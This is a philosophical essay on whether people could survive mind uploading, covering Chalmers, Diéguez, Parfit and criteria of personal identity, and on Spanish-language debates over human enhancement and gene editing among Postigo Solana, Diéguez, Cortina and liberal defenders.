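Most hopes of uploading rest on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature cry out and protect the wound. If a state in a silicon circuit played that role, it would be pain too.

Martín López Corredoira, an astrophysicist and philosopher in the Canary Islands, rejects mind uploading, although he is a materialist and does not appeal to a soul. In *Del hombre-máquina a la máquina-hombre* (2019), he draws on his own work. A computer simulation of a star gives numbers for its brightness but produces no light or heat. Similarly, he argues, a simulated desire is not a desire, so a simulated person would have no will to live. He would prefer philosophers to leave the subject to science fiction fans.

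Chalmers grants part of this. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts are organised. The dispute is over whether minds are more like rain or computers, and the example of the star doesn't settle it.

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with circuits that do exactly the same job, so that her behaviour never changes. Her consciousness could vanish with the replacement of one particular neuron, fade while she insists that nothing is different, or stay. He finds the first two very hard to believe, so he favours the third. Diéguez replies that if consciousness is a product of biology, the surgeons might slowly create a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing, and no test would reveal it. Chalmers accepts that this is logically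 possible, but they disagree about how seriously to take it. Diéguez also admits that the idea of zombies has problems.

### The copy argument

In 2001 Diéguez had taken a different line, which grants functionalism and turns it against uploading. It depends on the distinction between a type and its particular instances, or tokens. He later illustrated this with a story by Cervantes. If he spills coffee on his printout of *Rinconete y Cortadillo*, burns it and prints another, he has the same story but not the same sheets of paper. Applied to a man called Dave (the name Chalmers uses in his examples), the argument runs:

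1. A mental state's function makes it the type of state it is, so a brain and a machine can have states of the same type.
2. Each particular mental state is a particular functional state of one physical system.
3. Dave's brain and the machine are two physical systems.
4. So none of the machine's particular mental states is one of Dave's, however similar they are.
5. If the machine has none of Dave's particular mental states, it is not Dave.
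6. So the machine is not Dave, and its survival does not save him from death.

Diéguez illustrates the conclusion with a story by the philosophers Andrew Brook and Robert Stainton. A customer goes to the Centre for Eternal Life to have his mind moved to a rejuvenated body. He lies down, hears some humming, and the lights go out. When he gets up, an embarrassed attendant explains that the new body is ready and has his mind in it, but the power failed before the machine could destroy the old one. The attendant asks him to lie down again so that the machine can finish. Diéguez doubts that anyone, even Moravec or Minsky, would agree.

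The argument works against copies that exist alongside the original. Its weak step is the fifth, which Diéguez leaves unstated. Dave's particular mental states today are not the ones he had yesterday either, since those are over, so this step implies that nobody survives from one day to the next. Diéguez could answer that yesterday's states and today's both belong to Dave because the same brain produced them. But that answer makes identity depend on the continuity of the brain, and Moravec denies that this continuity matters. He thinks a person is a pattern that can continue in other material.

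Chalmers sets out a better argument against destructive uploading. If the copy is not Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into Dave. One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected with him. The copy would then be Dave only if the original had died, so whether Dave is in the machine would depend on what had happened to somebody else. Chalmers himself leans towards thinking people would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

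### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Chalmers is more confident about gradual uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. Call him Dave₀ at the start and Daveₙ after n months.

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.
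3. So Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is the same person as Dave₀.

Anyone who denies the first premise must say that replacing some small part kills Dave. But the surgeons could replace one neuron at a time, and it is hard to believe that replacing a single neuron would kill him. Chalmers adds that Dave could stay awake throughout, with one unbroken stream of consciousness.

Diéguez accepts that gradual replacement is the most favourable case for survival, but compares it to going bald. Losing a single hair doesn't make a man bald, but losing enough of them does. Dave's mental life might likewise change a little at each step until nothing of him was left. The comparison is imperfect, because each lost hair leaves the man a little less hairy, whereas a circuit that does everything the neuron did takes nothing from Dave's memory or character. The comparison works if the circuits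 are slightly faulty, as real ones might well be, or if living tissue is itself part of what Dave is.

The Argentine philosopher Mariano Asla takes the second view seriously. Defenders of gradual uploading often point out, as Moravec did, that the body replaces its atoms over the years and the person remains. Asla (2017), in *Transferencia de la mente (Mind up-loading)*, replies that new atoms leave the body's living structures intact, while silicon would replace those structures. He adds that this refutes only the comparison and does not prove gradual uploading impossible. Ostiz Blanco objects that brain functions overlap too much for anyone to transfer them one by one. This objection is stronger against Moravec, who imagined a surgeon moving functions in turn, than against replacing individual neurons.

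Diéguez remarks in passing that the surgeons could keep the neurons they remove and reassemble the original brain. This may be more damaging, because there would then be two candidates for being Dave, one with an unbroken stream of consciousness and the other with his brain, and the problem of copies would return.

### Seven criteria of identity

Whether Dave survives depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and philosophers disagree about that. Diéguez therefore goes through seven positions and asks what each implies.

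| What continuing as the same person requires | Could a person survive uploading? | Diéguez's comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same body, or at least the same brain | No | Gradual replacement seems to preserve the brain, but might destroy consciousness |
| Psychological continuity: memories, character, abilities | Possibly | Several copies could inherit them |
| Both of these together | No | The bodily half is missing |
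| The unbroken life of the organism | No | A machine is not that organism |
| A coherent life story | Possibly | The change may be too radical for one story |
| The same soul | Possibly | Few philosophers now accept a separable soul, and copying a brain need not move it |
| No informative criterion exists | Possibly | Nothing rules survival out |

By his own count, three of the seven positions rule out survival and four leave room for it, three of those with doubts. Yet he writes in the abstract that a person would not survive uploading according to "most" philosophical conceptions of identity. He reaches a majority only by counting the three doubtful positions as denying survival, but doubting whether someone would survive is different from concluding that she wouldn't. The article's conclusion that survival is extremely problematic is more accurate.

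Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which no view of personal identity had majority support; 34 per cent favoured a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey did not ask about uploading, but it did ask about a teleporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death.

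Some of the doubts are also weaker than others. Diéguez illustrates how a life story can break with a drug dealer who reforms, raises a family and becomes a respectable citizen. People may say he is no longer the same person, but they don't think the dealer died. The same reply can be made to the doubt about whether an upload could continue its old life project, in Ortega's sense, since people can abandon their projects and go on living.

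### Does identity matter?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is psychological continuity, whether or not it comes with identity. In one thought experiment, surgeons transplant the two halves of a dying man's brain into two bodies, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one. Yet what happened to him is hardly equivalent to death, since his memories and character continue in both patients.

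Diéguez grants Parfit's argument some force but says that it has convinced few people. Most analysts, he says, think that uploading kills a person unless the survivor is, in some strong sense, that same person. Some critics add that continuity preserves a person only if it does not divide, so the man in the example is gone and two new people have taken his place. But if only one transplant had worked, these critics could say that he survived, which implies that the success of the second operation kills him. That is hard to accept, even if Parfit has persuaded few philosophers.

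Walker also suggests that an uploaded person could survive as a type, much as *Hamlet* survives the loss of any one copy. Asla objects that a play has no point of view, and that few people would gladly let an improved copy take over their lives. He insists that immortality is worth wanting only if it solves the problem of one's own death. This requirement is stricter than Parfit's, and someone who accepted Parfit's view would not impose it.

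Asla's other objection is that an upload's testimony cannot settle whether the person survived. Suppose psychological continuity is enough for survival, and an upload wakes up and says it is Dave. Its statement counts as first-hand testimony only if Dave did survive, which is the point in question. A perfect copy would say the same with equal sincerity. Asla concludes that the question is undecidable, so a sceptic could not prove to the upload that Dave was dead either.

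## Human nature and human enhancement

Uploading is a remote prospect, but doctors already change living bodies with drugs and implants, and researchers are learning to edit genes. Postigo and Diéguez often reach similar verdicts on these interventions, although she argues from human nature and he thinks human nature cannot decide the matter.

### What counts as enhancement

Diéguez takes his definition of biomedical enhancement from the American philosopher Allen Buchanan. It is a deliberate intervention that improves a normal capacity or adds a new one by applying biomedical science directly to the body or brain. A drug that sharpens a healthy student's memory is enhancement, and so is an implant that lets someone see infrared light. A language course is not, because it doesn't apply biomedical science to the body or brain. Therapy restores what illness or injury has damaged, so the memory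 drug would be therapy for a patient with dementia.

Vaccination is a borderline case of enhancement. It gives a healthy person a resistance she did not have before, so it fits Buchanan's definition of enhancement. Yet doctors use it to prevent disease, and hardly anyone sees it as an attempt to surpass the human condition. The Chinese scientist who edited two girls' genes against HIV sought a similar resistance, but one they could pass on to their children. According to Quer (2022), in *Reseña de Cuerpos inadecuados*, Diéguez thinks the line between therapy and enhancement is blurrier than it looks.

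Rodríguez Comellas distinguishes treatment from enhancement by appealing to human nature. He argues that treatment presupposes a defect, and that nobody can identify a defect without some idea of what human beings are meant to be able to do. He is right that medicine needs a standard of normal functioning. But a doctor can get that standard from how eyes or kidneys work in most people, without assuming that they ought to work that way forever. Vaccination is also a problem for his argument, because it corrects no defect.

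### Postigo's account of human nature

Postigo Solana (2019), in *Bioética y transhumanismo desde la perspectiva de la naturaleza humana*, begins with the Greek idea of *physis*, or nature. Before this idea arose, she says, people believed in a cosmic order that only the gods could reveal, through oracles. Philosophers from Thales onwards supposed that human reason could understand that order unaided. The idea of nature was therefore liberating, whereas transhumanists tend to see nature as a restriction.

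The Greeks then asked what human nature was. In Homer, courage could raise a warrior almost to the level of the gods, whereas a dog could not become anything more than a dog. By Pindar's time, a wise man looked for his own excellence, just as a knife's excellence is to cut. Aristotle defined the human being as a rational and political animal, who becomes fully human by exercising reason among fellow citizens. This left out slaves and foreigners, and Postigo credits Christianity with correcting it by holding that all human beings have dignity before they have done anything to earn it.

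Throughout this history, she argues, people thought of the body as a foundation for reason and character. Radical transhumanists instead treat it as an ornament to alter at will. She calls the result "liquid nature", after the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's "liquid modernity", in which people make changes mainly so that the next change will be easier. The history shows where the concept came from, but not that it is true, and it leaves out the modern period, when philosophers raised the main objections to it.

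Postigo, who proposes a "third way" between biology and culture, also rejects the idea that people are only their thoughts and choices. She worries that some bioethicists, such as Peter Singer, count as persons only those who can think and choose, which would exclude a patient in a coma. She answers with the scholastic maxim that action follows being, meaning that someone has to exist before being able to think or choose. In her view, we find in ourselves inclinations to stay alive, to eat and to seek the truth, and we use practical reason to work out what is good in each situation.

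In her 2022 article, Postigo Solana draws on the Spanish philosopher Xavier Zubiri to explain intelligence. For Zubiri, intelligence is first of all noticing that things are what they are in their own right (*de suyo*), and calculation comes later. Postigo Solana argues that transhumanists hope to surpass human intelligence because they have mistaken it for calculation.

Postigo Solana (2025) argues in *Bioética y persona ante las tecnologías emergentes* that AI can simulate logical processes but cannot replicate human creativity, intentionality, emotion or mystery. She welcomes programs that detect tumours early, but thinks a health professional should always be involved and a machine should never tell a patient the diagnosis on its own. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against her claim about creativity, unless she means more by it than finding new and valuable ideas. Her medical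 advice holds even if she is wrong about creativity, because a frightened patient may need human company.

Postigo defends human nature, but she also argues in the 2022 article that greater capacities will not make people anything other than human, because people are human by being begotten by other humans. Archaeologists who see underground with a scanner are still human, and she thinks they would still be human with the scanner inside their bodies. She quotes the philosopher Julián Marías, who could imagine a human life lived in the form of a bird or an octopus. An upload would presumably not count as human under Postigo's criterion, since other humans would not have begotten it.

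But if enhancements cannot change human nature, they cannot be wrong because they change it. Her objections must depend on what they do to people who have that nature. In steps, her argument runs:

1. All human beings share a nature that includes reason and freedom as well as a vulnerable body, with inclinations towards goods such as life and truth.
2. Whoever has this nature has dignity, from conception to natural death and whatever his or her abilities.
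3. Dignity forbids treating a human being as a mere instrument. It requires that an intervention serve the good of the whole person and be just to others, including future generations.
4. So an intervention is acceptable only if its aim, its means and its foreseeable effects all meet these conditions.

In 2019, Postigo Solana expected people to live many more years and to carry nanotechnological implants. She accepted that some enhancement could be ethical, if bioethicists studied each technique separately. Her *Transhumanismo, mejoramiento humano y desafíos bioéticos de las tecnologías emergentes* (2021) offered questions for researchers to ask before trying such technologies on people. In 2022 she described prudent improvements as another chapter in human culture.

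By 2025 she was stricter. She accepts safe and proven gene editing in somatic cells, which patients do not pass on. She rejects embryo selection and wants brain–machine interfaces used only for therapy. She also opposes germline editing, which would affect a patient's descendants, as long as its effects remain uncertain.

Several of these verdicts don't depend on a theory of human nature, since anyone who cares about harm can object to an edit with unknown effects. The theory matters most for embryos, because under the second premise they have the same dignity as adults. In 2022 she advised against acting in doubtful cases unless it is clear that there will be no negative effects, a standard that few new medicines could meet.

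David Hume pointed out that factual statements alone do not imply what anyone ought to do. The fact that we are mortal, for example, does not show that we should remain so. Postigo replies that her opponents first remove purposes from their account of human nature and then object that no ethics follows from it. If our nature is rational and directed towards ends, a description of it already includes what is good for us, much as a description of a knife implies what a good knife is. She raises an objection similar to Hume's when she accuses transhumanists of inferring what technology should do from what it can do.

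Her reply is plausible for broad goods such as health and knowledge, but it helps less when inclinations conflict. Wanting to overcome one's limits is as human as wanting to eat, so practical reason needs a further standard to choose between such inclinations. When she judges particular cases, she relies mostly on harm, freedom and justice, which people who reject her view of nature also accept as standards.

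### Diéguez and the life project

Diéguez called one section of his 2017 book "Human Nature Does Not Have the Answer". His reason is partly biological. As Quer reports, he argues in *Cuerpos inadecuados* that a species is a lineage, that people are human because they descend from other humans, and that not even the genome defines us. He also considers looser ideas of human nature, such as a cluster of traits that tend to occur together, though none is essential. Such ideas can describe what people are like, but if gene editing changed what was typical, the description would have to change too.

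He and Postigo therefore agree that human descent makes someone human. She adds that being human confers a dignity that limits what anyone may do. He doubts that dignity can settle much, because both sides in the debate over euthanasia appeal to it. Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas appealed to dignity to reject all germline interventions. Diéguez objects that they concentrate on extreme cases, such as parents who choose their children's traits on a whim. He also argues that editing would not take away a child's freedom, because genes do not determine how people live.

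Diéguez's *La acción tecnológica desde la perspectiva orteguiana* (2014) proposed that Ortega's notions of life project and well-being could answer transhumanism without appealing to an essential human nature. Ortega wrote that man has no nature, but a history. People use technology to change their surroundings. In an interview with Catalán, Diéguez explained that technology also meets needs, such as music and reading, that are unnecessary for survival but make a life human. It lets people become, in Ortega's phrase, "novelists" of themselves.

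Echeverría (2021), who reviewed both of Diéguez's books for a journal of Ortega studies, stresses the human ability to withdraw into oneself, which transhumanists neglect. Without it, people could hardly work out what they want. Ortega wrote in the 1930s of a "crisis of desires", in which technology advances so fast that people no longer know what to use it for, and Diéguez thinks the phrase fits AI today. His argument about enhancement runs:

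1. There is no fixed set of human traits that science and technology must never touch.
2. Human beings have always used technology to make themselves and their lives.
3. A technology is worth having if it serves a life that people have good reason to want, and does not ruin other people's lives.
4. So people should ask what kind of life an enhancement is for and what it would do to society, not whether it is natural.

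His clearest example is longer life. He told Catalán that a few more healthy decades would be desirable because they would help people complete a meaningful life project, though not necessarily make them happier. His main worry is that a rich elite would turn its economic advantages into biological ones. Transhumanists reply that prices will fall, as they did for mobile phones, but he points out that the elite would be ahead in the meantime. He wants strict regulation and thinks it need not hold technology back, since aviation has benefited from being regulated.

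### What makes one project better than another?

Marcos (2018), in *Bases filosóficas para una crítica al transhumanismo*, agrees with Diéguez that we should judge these technologies one by one, but asks by what criterion. If human beings have no nature, he argues, it is hard to say why becoming posthuman is a worse life project than learning the violin. He concludes that Ortega's philosophy of technology is original but gives no working criterion. He also thinks that Diéguez has rejected only a Platonic idea of human nature, and that an Aristotelian one, concerned with how living creatures of a certain kind flourish, is the best source of criteria.

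Diéguez grants that a society needs clear, shared criteria for what is properly human and what is worth changing. He told Catalán that these criteria must stay open to revision, because nobody can know the moral ideals of future generations. This explains how a society might decide, but a society can also agree on something cruel. Ortega's idea of a life project supplies one test, because such a project requires someone who can form it and change her mind about it. An enhancement that made people docile would fail this test, but the test does not rank the projects that pass.

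Diéguez also seems to rely on an idea of the human that he has not defined. In 2017 he concentrated on enhancement that would leave people "recognisably human". In a passage of *Cuerpos inadecuados* that Echeverría quotes, he warns that people will sooner or later have to choose between working for the human and working for the posthuman. But if human beings have no nature, only a history, the posthuman could be the next stage of that history. He could answer that he means the interests of actual human beings, whom the change might harm. That is a good reason for caution, but it is a reason to protect people rather than the human form of life.

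In *Los desafíos éticos del transhumanismo*, Cortina (2022) offers a standard that Diéguez could adopt without accepting that humans have an essence. She discusses the cybernetic branch of transhumanism, but her "ethic of cordial reason" also applies to genetic enhancement. She argues that we become persons by recognising one another as partners in dialogue, who have dignity and not a price. The people a technology will affect should therefore decide how to use it, in open dialogue and with reliable information. She adds that creating a superior species could divide the world into masters and slaves, and that those slaves would have less choice than even the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

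On this view, a life project is unacceptable if it depends on other people accepting a place they would refuse. This standard is harder to apply to an embryo, which cannot take part in the dialogue, so others have to judge what the future child could accept.

Rodríguez Comellas tries to keep the idea of human nature without treating it as a fixed essence. He calls it an open and vulnerable structure, and the basis of equality and moral responsibility. In his view, we can reduce our vulnerability but could not eliminate it and remain human. He accepts improvements within the limits of someone's personal identity, because going beyond them would produce a different person. But he admits these limits are fuzzy, so they are of little use in the disputed cases.

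He also disagrees with Postigo about where transhumanists go wrong. She says they deny that nature has purposes. He follows the philosopher Michael Hauskeller in saying they have replaced the old purpose with a new one, the posthuman. His view better explains why some transhumanists speak of a duty to enhance ourselves, since staying as we are is a failure only if we are meant to become something else.

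### The liberal case

Diéguez spent a year at the Oxford centre that Savulescu directed, and knows the liberal defence of enhancement well. This defence starts from the principle that adults should be free to change their own bodies if they harm nobody else. Its proponents also point out that parents already shape their children through schools, diet and music lessons. If a genetic edit were as safe as these and gave a child more choices in life, they argue that being genetic would not be reason enough to ban it. Some proponents call the voluntary selection or editing of embryos "liberal eugenics", to distinguish it from the coercive state programmes of the twentieth century.

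Bostrom's duty to improve the species is hard to reconcile with the freedom this argument starts from, and critics doubt that enhancement would stay voluntary. *Transhumanismo y modificación genética prenatal* (2023) disputes Bostrom's assumptions that his project coerces nobody and that it is free of political, economic and ideological interests. Rodríguez Comellas expects people with enhanced bodies to set the standard, and employers and insurers to discriminate against everyone else. Parents who refused an enhancement would then put their child at a disadvantage. The objection is serious, but it supports public access and laws against discrimination at least as well as it supports a ban.

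Postigo Solana objects on political grounds that each new liberty brings new legislation, so people who demand a right to enhancement in the name of freedom will end up with a more powerful state. But the same argument would count against protecting embryos, which would also require legislation.

### Two gene edits

Suppose a couple's embryo has a gene that causes a fatal childhood disease, and doctors could correct it so that neither the child nor her descendants would have the disease. Another couple has a healthy embryo and wants a heritable edit that would make the child much more intelligent. The second edit is much further from being possible, because intelligence depends on upbringing and on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects.

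As long as such edits are unsafe, all these positions give grounds for rejecting both. Even a liberal has to object, because the child would suffer the harm without having chosen the risk. The table shows what each position implies if both become safe. Where an author has not given a verdict on a case, the entry is inferred from the author's principles.

| Position | Edit against the disease | Edit for intelligence |
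| --- | --- | --- |
| Postigo Solana | Possibly acceptable as therapy, but not if developing it destroys embryos | Wrong, because it values human life by its abilities |
| Marcos | Acceptable, because it protects healthy development | Depends on whether it helps the child flourish as a human being |
| Rodríguez Comellas | Acceptable, because it cures a disease | Suspect, because it treats ordinary ability as a defect |
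| Diéguez | Acceptable under regulation | Perhaps acceptable, if it serves good life projects and creates no biological elite |
| Cortina | Acceptable if the people affected could agree to it | Unacceptable if it creates a superior class |
| Liberal defenders | Parents may choose it, and perhaps should | Parents may choose it |

Diéguez, the liberals and Rodríguez Comellas reach similar verdicts on the disease for different reasons, and the difference would matter for an edit that protected a healthy child from HIV. Diéguez and the liberals could approve of that edit for the same reasons as before, but Rodríguez Comellas would have to explain why it is acceptable when there is no defect to repair.

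Postigo and Diéguez both worry that access to genetic edits for higher intelligence would be unequal. Much of Diéguez's objection would disappear if a public health service offered the edits to everyone. Postigo would still object, because parents and doctors would be judging a child's life by how well the child performs.

Diéguez and Postigo Solana also differ over research already under way. Diéguez told Catalán, without raising any objection, that scientists are editing human embryos to remove genetic diseases and must destroy them at fourteen days. Postigo Solana considers such experiments unethical, so in her view editing out a disease might be a good treatment that nobody can develop by acceptable means. She also rejects the existing alternative, in which doctors test several embryos and implant a healthy one, because it discriminates against the others.
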